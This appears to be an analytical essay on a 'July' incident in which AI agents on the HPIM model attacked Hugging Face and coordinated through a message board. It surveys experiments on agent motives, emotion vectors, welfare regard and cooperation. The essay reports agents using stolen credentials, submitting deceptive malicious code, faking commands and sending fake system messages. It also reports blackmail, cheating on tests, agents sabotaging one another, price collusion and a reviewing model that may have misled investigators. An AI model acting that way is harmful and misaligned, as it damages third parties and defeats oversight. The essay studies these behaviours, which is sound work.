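Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x when the sentence is present, and p′(x) is its probability when the idea is completely absent. If removing the idea changes nothing, D is 0. For self-preservation, D was about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were only two outcomes, each equally likely at first, that would be a shift of two to four percentage points. Sentences in which a model worked out its plan, such as deciding what to put in the email to the executive, had a larger effect.

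Macar and colleagues conclude that the lines about survival were more like after-the-fact justifications than causes. This is convincing about the lines but less so about the motive, because the model could still read in the story that Alex was about to be replaced. A tendency to avoid replacement could have influenced the plan directly, without the model writing about survival.

If HPIM resembled these models, KAM1196A's remark about fairness might have mattered less than its more ordinary remark that its own run had lost value. To test this, someone would have to restart the run repeatedly from just before the fairness remark, keep fairness and promises out of the text, and count how often the agent still agreed.

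Researchers can test whether an agent's words affect its actions by editing them, but a clumsy edit could make it seem that the words had no effect when they did. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences to discourage blackmail, the models mostly went on as before. The researchers then let a model propose its own sentences at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. These worked much better, and in some cases blackmail stopped entirely.

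### What could be behind an "OH MY GOD!"

When agents use emotional language, researchers can also look inside the model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories about it and subtracted the average for all emotions. This left a pattern of activity, called a vector, for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm".

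The vectors respond to meaning, not just emotional words. For example, their activity changed when the researchers raised the dose from safe to dangerous in a message about taking a painkiller.

Changing the vectors also changed what the model did. In the blackmail story, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail 22% of the time. Adding a little of the "desperate" vector to its activity raised this to 72%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to 0%. The researchers also gave the model seven programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, which is close to what many of the July agents faced. It cheated about 5% of the time when they strongly suppressed the vector and about 70% when they strongly increased it.

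The model's writing didn't always show this. On one of the programming tasks, adding desperation raised cheating from 30% to 100%, but in one example from Sofroniew and colleagues, the model reasoned its way to the cheat in an even, businesslike tone. When they suppressed calm instead, the model cheated just as reliably but wrote things like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." We therefore can't judge how strongly such a state affects an agent by how emotional its writing sounds.

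If someone could look inside HPIM at the moment an agent found the message board and wrote "OH MY GOD!", they would probably find a pattern for excitement or surprise. That alone would mean little, because the emotion vectors in Sonnet 4.5 follow whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, including the emotions of a user or a character in a story. A model that was only writing in an excited style would presumably show the pattern too.

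Suppressing the pattern as the agent opened the board would be more informative. If the agent wrote a flatter sentence but still joined in, the excitement was a matter of style. If it lost interest in the other agents, the excitement had some of the effects that excitement has in people. Neither result would show that the agent felt anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour like those of a person under the influence of an emotion, and they make no claim about experience.

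In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg (2026) questions even the word "functional" and compares the findings with what emotions do in living things. One difference is that emotions persist. A person who has just had terrible news is still sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas the vectors mostly follow the current text. An excited line written when an agent finds the board is therefore no evidence that the agent is excited an hour later.

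"Super desperate" is probably the emotional term in Patel's essay that research like this could best support. In Sonnet 4.5, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model failed one test after another, and when it registered how much of its budget it had used. The July agents had impossible tasks and limited budgets. But HPIM is another company's model, and nobody has published measurements of its internal activity.

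### Why a hundred agents joined the attack

These are all the reasons for joining the attack on Hugging Face in a count that Wijk and colleagues had AI agents make for 100 of the attackers. The count is largely unchecked.

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to its task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
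| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective, or reciprocity | 21 |

The numbers add up to 367, an average of about 3.7 reasons per agent. Only three of the 100 agents did not want something from the scorer, so at least 18 of the 21 that mentioned helping also did. At least 54 mentioned neither an assignment nor the other agents' benefit. The AI agents also picked a main motive for each agent. It was the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30, which leaves only about ten whose main motive could have been to help.

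Most of the agents wanted something that could help them pass, which doesn't look much like a selfless collective. But knowledge of the scorer was useful to everyone, so we can't tell from that label whom an agent wanted it for, and some wanted it for more than one purpose. JAN183411, which became one of the attack's main coordinators, hoped to find hidden records of its own task and added that it "can help broader ecosystem" (raw).

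Mentioning peers isn't always a sign of generosity either. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task, then wrote (raw), "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Here the agent uses its peers' behavior as an excuse, and it could have written this without caring whether any of them passed.

Joining the attack also differs greatly from ending one's run, because an agent that joined used some of its budget but kept running, while one that submitted early lost whatever budget it had left. We therefore can't use the table to explain why EARLY[big] agreed to end early, and nobody has made a similar count for the volunteers.

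We have five fragments of the agents' own words, which Wijk and colleagues offer as examples of "substantial peer altruism". In two of them, from EARLY[big] and the agent that accepted "permadeath", the agent also points to its own poor prospects. A third is KAM1196A's remark about obeying the collective. Only the other two, about sending back reports on the scorer, are mainly about helping others, and they come from agents that were about to submit anyway and so did not have the most to lose.

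### From the transcripts to the quotations

Hardly anyone has read the original transcripts. Rao points out that AI agents analysed what the July agents had written, people wrote a report from that analysis, and others retold the report. He warns that at each stage it is tempting to treat the categories used in the previous account as observations.

Many of the best-known cases came from a search designed to find them. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for agents that helped others without a clear benefit to their own task, and rate each example from 1 to 5 for how important or interesting it was. Other Sol agents then read the highest-rated examples, along with some random ones, and wrote up the most noteworthy. This is a sensible way to find out whether something happened, but it will turn up moving cases even if they are rare, so it can make agents seem more devoted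 to one another than they usually were.

Sol's habit of adopting the viewpoint of the agent it was reading makes this worse. One July agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The Sol agent that wrote up the case didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second Sol agent review the write-up, it suggested that the first agent might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the board had approved it. An analyst that accepts the board's approval as real authority will probably also accept "for the team" as a real reason. Its account will then make the July agents seem like members of an organisation with proper procedures, although they had only a shared folder in which anyone could post.

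Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them on purpose. Its mistakes can also hide purposeful behaviour, as when one search for faked commands missed those of PHASEONE10841.

Another problem is that the table of motives has no row for an agent that joined without one. Yet Wijk and colleagues write that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and often joined a project "without much deliberation". They paraphrase one agent as simply deciding that it needed "to urgently join the current team". Even if many agents joined out of habit, a program told to look for motives could still have found three or four for each.

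The paraphrases can change how an agent comes across. "Collective" and "sacrifice" both appear in the raw text, but "altruistic" appears only in paraphrases of the agents' reasoning. The report also seems to paraphrase one passage twice, with the agent's report on the scorer described as "helpful for our peers" in one version and as something that "helps my peers" in the other.

That small difference is part of a pattern. In the raw fragments, agents mostly write "we" or leave out the subject, while in the paraphrases they mostly write "I", in complete sentences. One quotation mixes the two, with "our repo" in the raw part and "I issued a 'HOLD'" in the paraphrased part. Complete sentences are easier to follow, but they also make a run of clipped notes sound like one person thinking aloud. When the paraphrase has an "I" giving something up for "my peers", the wording itself already suggests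 self-sacrifice.

Wijk and colleagues included more than a hundred raw fragments in their private report to OpenAI. They were allowed to publish thirty, and chose the ones they considered most important. Many of the transcripts run to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), and most of that is presumably routine work on files and commands. A line about fairness seems more significant on a page of selected quotations than it would in the full transcript. Nobody has counted how often agents wrote such lines, or how often they wrote them and then did something else.

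Access to HPIM would have helped the investigators most. Without it, they could not restart a run with one sentence changed or examine the model's internal activity, so they could not tell whether an agent's stated reason caused its action or only accompanied it. When no one can test this, readers tend to take the stated reason as the real one, and the agents seem to have known exactly why they acted. OpenAI says it encrypted the model, not that it deleted it, so the company could presumably still run these tests. It could start with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose transcripts are also in the collection.

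## What experiments show about models helping other models

In July, most of the agents that took risks for others ran on the same model as the agents they helped. Recruiters had asked many of them to do it, many thought their own runs were nearly worthless, and they had been reading a board full of talk about the collective. These conditions occurred together, so we can't tell from the record which of them mattered. In an experiment, researchers can change one condition and keep the rest the same. Nobody has published such tests of HPIM, but several groups have tested other models in situations that have something in common with July.

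### Giving up jobs, capacity and money

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested five models from different companies (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) in seven settings where one model could do something for another. All three researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, or in its fellows programme.

The setting closest to July is a queue for shared computers. One agent has six jobs waiting, which will finish just before a fixed deadline. A second agent arrives with six much shorter jobs and will finish none of them unless the first gives up a place. The instructions don't mention sharing or competing. Every job that an agent gave up could otherwise have finished in time.

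Agents face a similar choice in two other settings. In one, an agent can clear another agent's whole backlog of software tests by handing over a quarter of its own computing capacity. In the other, it can pay for all eight items on another agent's shopping list by leaving one of its own six items unbought.

| Model | Share of its own jobs given up | Sessions in which it shared capacity | Sessions in which it shared money |
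|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19% | 36% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23% | 95% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16% | 86% | 8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 34% | 88% | 19% |
| Kimi K3 | 18% | 98% | 4% |

GPT-5.5 and Kimi seemed more generous than Claude in the capacity results, but less generous in the money results.

The wording of the task may explain much of this. In the capacity setting, agents were told to do "what the situation calls for". In the money setting, they were told to complete their assigned purchases "end to end", and GPT-5.5 kept replying that a transfer would stop it from completing its list. The two settings also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. But in another test, Cassel and colleagues changed only Claude's role in the capacity setting. Claude nearly always shared when its instructions made dividing up capacity part of its role, and almost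 never did when they made it responsible for its own service.

That is good evidence that agents defer to instructions, at least their original ones. In July those instructions were to pass a test, so agents that deferred to them would make few sacrifices. They might make many if they also treated assignments on the board as instructions.

Requests from other agents may also have mattered. When Grok was the agent waiting in the queue, it asked for a place in only 23% of runs and got little. The other models asked in at least 86% of runs and got two or three times as much. But the experiment did not vary whether an agent asked, and Grok may have differed in other ways.

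Agents often resisted pressure from other agents. Ten times, a waiting Gemini agent sent another agent a fake system message telling it to cancel its jobs. The recipients generally recognized the messages as fake, and one answered, "Nice try, but I know that's just a DM from you". In July, an agent restarted an attack after another agent simply told it "GO", although it had already wanted to continue.

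### Why the regard is only "apparent"

Cassel and colleagues define welfare regard as a tendency to take into account whether an action would help or hurt "potential welfare subjects", and to do so "for their own sake". The definition doesn't require the helper to feel anything, and the word "potential" leaves open whether the other model has any welfare to protect. Several of the measurements are also purely functional. The researchers counted the jobs an agent gave up from the queue's records and read money transfers from a ledger.

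The researchers claim to measure only *apparent* regard, though, because "for their own sake" describes a motive, and a ledger doesn't record motives. An agent might share because it has a general habit of being helpful, follows human norms, or assumes that everyone involved has the same goal. Cassel and colleagues are similarly cautious about July. They think agents may have treated the whole group as themselves, in which case their sacrifices weren't for others.

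The researchers still rely on a comparison with people to decide what is good for a model. They assume that kindness, finishing a task and being able to leave an unpleasant conversation are good for it because they are good for people, and they admit that this may be wrong.

In one experiment, a model manages another model whose code keeps attracting insults from a reviewing program, and AI judges decide whether the manager consoles it. Claude consoled the other model in 69% of episodes, and Grok did so in 1%. But the researchers had told the insulted model that its treatment affects it and that it should tell its manager so. A considerate human manager would write a consoling reply, so imitation of human text explains the result as well as concern for the other model does. In 91% of the episodes where the manager offered consolation, it also told the other model to ignore the insults, possibly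 to keep it working.

Low scores can mislead in the same way. When an agent posted on a shared forum about its struggles with a mathematical proof, Grok never offered comfort or help. But Grok was mostly posting the word "idle", and about 88% of its 37,119 messages were exact duplicates. Cassel and colleagues conclude that it had fallen into a loop and failed to engage, so its score of zero is not evidence of its attitude to the other agent.

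### Cost, distress and size

The researchers studied Claude in more detail by changing one feature of the situation at a time.

In one experiment, Claude monitored conversations, including some in which one agent insulted another, and could let each one continue or step in. To vary what Claude would give up by helping, the researchers changed how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it stepped in, and stated that number in the instructions. In three of the six conversations tested, Claude always stepped in when at most one other conversation would go unreviewed, but did so 48% of the time when the number was 30 and 18% when it was 200. In the other three, it stepped in at least 80% of the time whatever the number.

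We would expect this decline from an agent that weighs losses against gains. But the losses fell on other conversations, and Claude gave up nothing of its own. Claude was also instructed to keep conversations healthy, so it may have been deciding how to do its job well.

The researchers gave Claude a ticket that would take the rest of its session and showed it one message from an agent working on a hard proof. Claude could reply or continue its own work. The researchers varied how much distress the message expressed and ran 150 trials at each level. Claude replied in at most 1.3% of trials at each level from no distress to moderate distress, in 94.7% at high distress, and in all trials at extreme distress.

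Cassel and colleagues interpret this as a response to distress, but Claude may have been responding to a need for help, whatever emotion came with it. They had another model rate each message for distress from 0 to 3, and it gave the "moderate" and "high" messages the same score, 2. Yet the reply rate was 0.7% for the moderate message and 94.7% for the high one. The moderate message ends with "Regrouping now", which suggests that the writer has a next step, while the writer of the high one has been "stuck for hours" and doubts it can finish. Testing a calm message that plainly asks for rescue would separate the two explanations.

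The results on model size are the most suggestive of concern for the other model's welfare. Users asked Claude to write experiments that might be unpleasant for the model under test, for example by giving it an unsolvable puzzle and repeatedly telling it that it was wrong. Across 66 models, Claude objected more when the model was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean that its objections always rose with size). Adding the models' scores on a standard knowledge test did not improve on size as a predictor of how much Claude objected. In one case Claude reasoned that "lying to a 0.5B parameter model isn't a meaningful ethical issue" (0.5B is half a billion).

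Deference can't easily explain this pattern, because the requests differed only in the model's name, but imitation can, since people also argue that larger models are more likely to have experiences. Claude's concern also depended on how the user presented the work. In one of these experiments, it voiced concern in 38% of cases when the user gave no reason for the research and 98% when the user mentioned AI welfare. Cassel and colleagues suggest that Claude's regard "might not be that deeply internalized".

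### Does it matter that the other agent is a copy?

Averaged over the seven settings, Claude showed apparent regard for other Claude models 48% of the time and for models from other companies 36% of the time. Gemini also favoured its own family, while Grok treated other Grok agents worse. The researchers report no such overall preference in GPT-5.5, which comes from the company that made HPIM. Claude's preference in the monitoring setting disappeared when they repeated the test.

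The money setting provides the clearest evidence. Claude faced either another Claude or GPT-5.5, and the researchers varied the name it saw independently of the model it faced. Claude gave money in 55% of sessions when it saw the name Claude and in 21% when it saw the name GPT-5.5. The other agent's actual identity made almost no difference (37% against 39%). Claude therefore responded to the other agent's apparent identity, even though that agent's behaviour could have revealed which model it was.

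Claude hardly mentioned this in its visible explanations. With agents labelled as Claude, it usually cited efficiency, and with others it cited a focus on its own task. In a further run, the researchers could see summaries of Claude's reasoning, and the other agent's identity came up in half the sessions. According to one summary, both desks were "effectively run by copies of me".

That remark fits regard for similar models, but it also fits a selfish calculation in which each copy expects the other to choose as it does. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) looked at the second possibility in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* They had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and eight nearly always defected. The researchers then told the models how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. As the number rose, six models switched from always defecting to always cooperating,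 most between 60% and 80%.

In their written reasoning, the models focused mainly on their own payoffs. They increasingly argued that a similar player would make the same choice, and they hardly ever mentioned the good of both players. This suggests that their choices towards copies came from reasoning about payoffs rather than concern for the copies, as far as we can trust what models write and the AI judge that classified it.

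This result is hard to apply to July for two reasons. The effect was much weaker with more than two players, and hundreds of agents used the board. It also varied greatly between models. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity but never at 100%. With only ten trials per condition, the cooperation rates are rough estimates, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

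Copies can also act alike without reasoning about it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents independently called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Similarity didn't make the agents cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where they all settled on one strategy and then all defected at once, which hurt every one of them.

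Anthropic calls this conformity, although the agents that chose the same name had no group to give in to, only the same model and prompt. The word fits better in another of its experiments, where groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts given to all four favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had information that pointed to the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

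Human groups make the same mistake, so the result is compatible with both imitation and deference to an apparent majority. It involves no sacrifice, but it suggests how a message board full of agents that agree with one another could lead a newcomer to go along with them. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to be more varied because they will have different histories. The July agents had different tasks, but they shared a model, a test and a message board.

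### Does more reasoning make a model selfish?

In October 2025, SciTechDaily published a press text from Carnegie Mellon University under the headline *AI Is Learning to Be Selfish, Study Warns*. The underlying paper, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), reports a narrower result than the headline, from a public goods game.

Four players each receive the same number of points, say 100, and either keep them or put them all into a pool. The game doubles the pool and divides it equally. A player that contributes gets back

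2 × 100 / 4 = 50

points from its own contribution, so it loses 50 whatever the others do, while each of them gains 50. If all four contribute, each ends up with 200.

GPT-4o, which answers without a separate stage of reasoning, contributed its points in 96 of 100 trials. OpenAI's o1, which reasons first, contributed in 20. The researchers also made GPT-4o reason in steps, and its contribution rate fell by about 60% when it used five or six steps. This second test is stronger because the model stayed the same. The result supports an explanation based on payoffs, in which a model that spells out the consequences more often concludes that keeping the points earns more.

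Results from other companies' models were already mixed in 2025. With reasoning, contributions from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 100 to 2, but those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 99 to 93. DeepSeek's V3 contributed only 23 times without any reasoning stage. Li and Shirado point out that AI needn't follow the human pattern, and that careful thought could in principle lead a model that starts out greedy to give instead.

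All of these models are now old, and later work gives a more mixed picture. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 adjusted mainly to how their partner played, while the emotion their partner displayed had no overall effect. They cooperated every time in a game where cooperating is always the better choice, which looks more like sensitivity to payoffs than selfishness.

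Memory can also reduce cooperation in some models. According to *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout always cooperated in a public goods game when it couldn't see earlier rounds, but only about 70% of the time when it could see the last 80 rounds. Llama 3.3 70B almost always cooperated in both cases. Both models answered without reasoning, so reasoning didn't cause Scout's drop in cooperation.

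In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), some models withheld help even though they had nothing to gain by it and helping had no downside, so payoffs can't explain their behavior. In their private notes, these models often wrote about leverage and bargaining. The paper acknowledges that such notes may be after-the-fact justifications. If the notes do reflect the models' reasons, the models were imitating people in a market, although nothing in the situation called for bargaining.

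The July agents don't fit the headline either. According to OpenAI, the agents that drove the incident reasoned an extraordinary amount and shared more than any of these games required.

### Agents that get in one another's way

In all the experiments so far, agents could in principle help each other. But when agents compete for the same scarce resource or have incompatible orders, even copies of one model can do each other a lot of harm.

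*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven agents competed for a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. Each agent was a tiny model that received only a row of digits showing how many agents had tried for the resource in recent rounds, and predicted the next digit. Separate code turned each prediction into a probability of trying, and more code sorted the agents into groups. The paper calls the groups that emerged tribes and compares them to the boys in *Lord of the Flies*, but the models received no information about which group they were in.

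When the resource had room for fewer than about half the agents, suitably weighted coin tosses would have overloaded it less often than the most elaborate system did. With more room, the elaborate system did better. This is useful for planning electric car charging stations, but it doesn't favour any of the explanations for July. Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups by themselves.

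Larger models can overload a shared system too. When Anthropic gave agents a job queue with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with automatic requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each agent was following its own instructions, but their combined requests left almost no capacity for any of them.

In Anthropic's experiment on incompatible goals, three copies of the same model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none had any information about the others. The agents soon treated the others' obstruction as deliberate. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that kept killing the others' processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

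Anthropic ran this 120 times per model. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent locked the others out. In several of these runs, the agents agreed to test which version of the program ran fastest, and those with slower versions then gave up the tasks their users had assigned.

The sabotage is better explained by deference, since each agent persisted with its assigned task. Running on the same model didn't prevent the sabotage. But Anthropic doesn't report telling the agents that they were copies, and Claude's behaviour in the money experiment depended on being told this. The truces are harder to classify. An agent that honours an agreement after losing is keeping a commitment, as KAM1196A said it would, but a clean end to the conflict may also have seemed the best result still available.

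Agents can also cooperate closely without any regard for one another. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a simulated market and told each to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they read the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny. Reasoning about profit is enough to explain this cooperation, though a description of only the messages, such as one agent's "happy to coordinate", would make it sound like friendship.

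### What happens to an agent that objects

A few of the July agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but this didn't stop it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found something similar in teams that had no plan to break any rules. They compared single agents with teams running on the same model across ten business-consulting tasks and two software tasks. In each task, a less ethical solution could bring better business results.

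Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents. In one task, a bank wanted more profit from its loans. Shen and colleagues report in a shorter summary that the single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because this would be predatory lending. The team proposed finding borrowers in poor areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

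Single agents refused tasks more often than teams did, but about 78% of the ethics gap in the consulting tasks remained after the researchers removed all refusals. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

The transcripts suggest how this happened. Managers split the work into narrow parts, and an agent that only had to search the web or forecast costs seldom considered the whole plan. Other agents did not reply to those that raised ethical concerns, and then stopped including them in emails. In a software task, one agent approved another agent's plan to maximise misinformation, even though it had built a more balanced system itself.

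The last case supports deference as an explanation, and the rest can be explained by agents doing their assigned parts, without supposing that they were loyal to the team. The effect also depends on the model. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost vanished in the consulting tasks and one software task but stayed the same size in the other software task. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for the two GPT models they tested, so they claim only that the effect exists in some realistic cases.

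### The missing variable

Copies of Claude gave each other money in one experiment and killed each other's programs in another. GPT-5.5 shared almost always or almost never, depending on what it was sharing and how its instructions described the job. Neither a general "solidarity" among models nor a general "selfishness" would predict both the sabotage and agents giving up jobs they could have finished. Any explanation of what happened in July has to identify which features of that situation led the agents to help.

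None of these experiments varied the risk that a helper would lose its own run. An agent that gives up a place in the queue finishes fewer jobs but keeps running, whereas a volunteer in July could lose its whole run and its only chance of passing. Cassel and colleagues varied how much would be lost by helping, but the loss fell on other conversations. In the experiment on distress, the agent risked its own work, but the risk was the same every time.

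Nobody seems to have varied how much an agent believes it will lose when its own run is at stake. The July cases depend on this, because EARLY[big] and KAM1196A both agreed while thinking that their runs had already lost value. We don't know whether either would have agreed if it had expected to pass.
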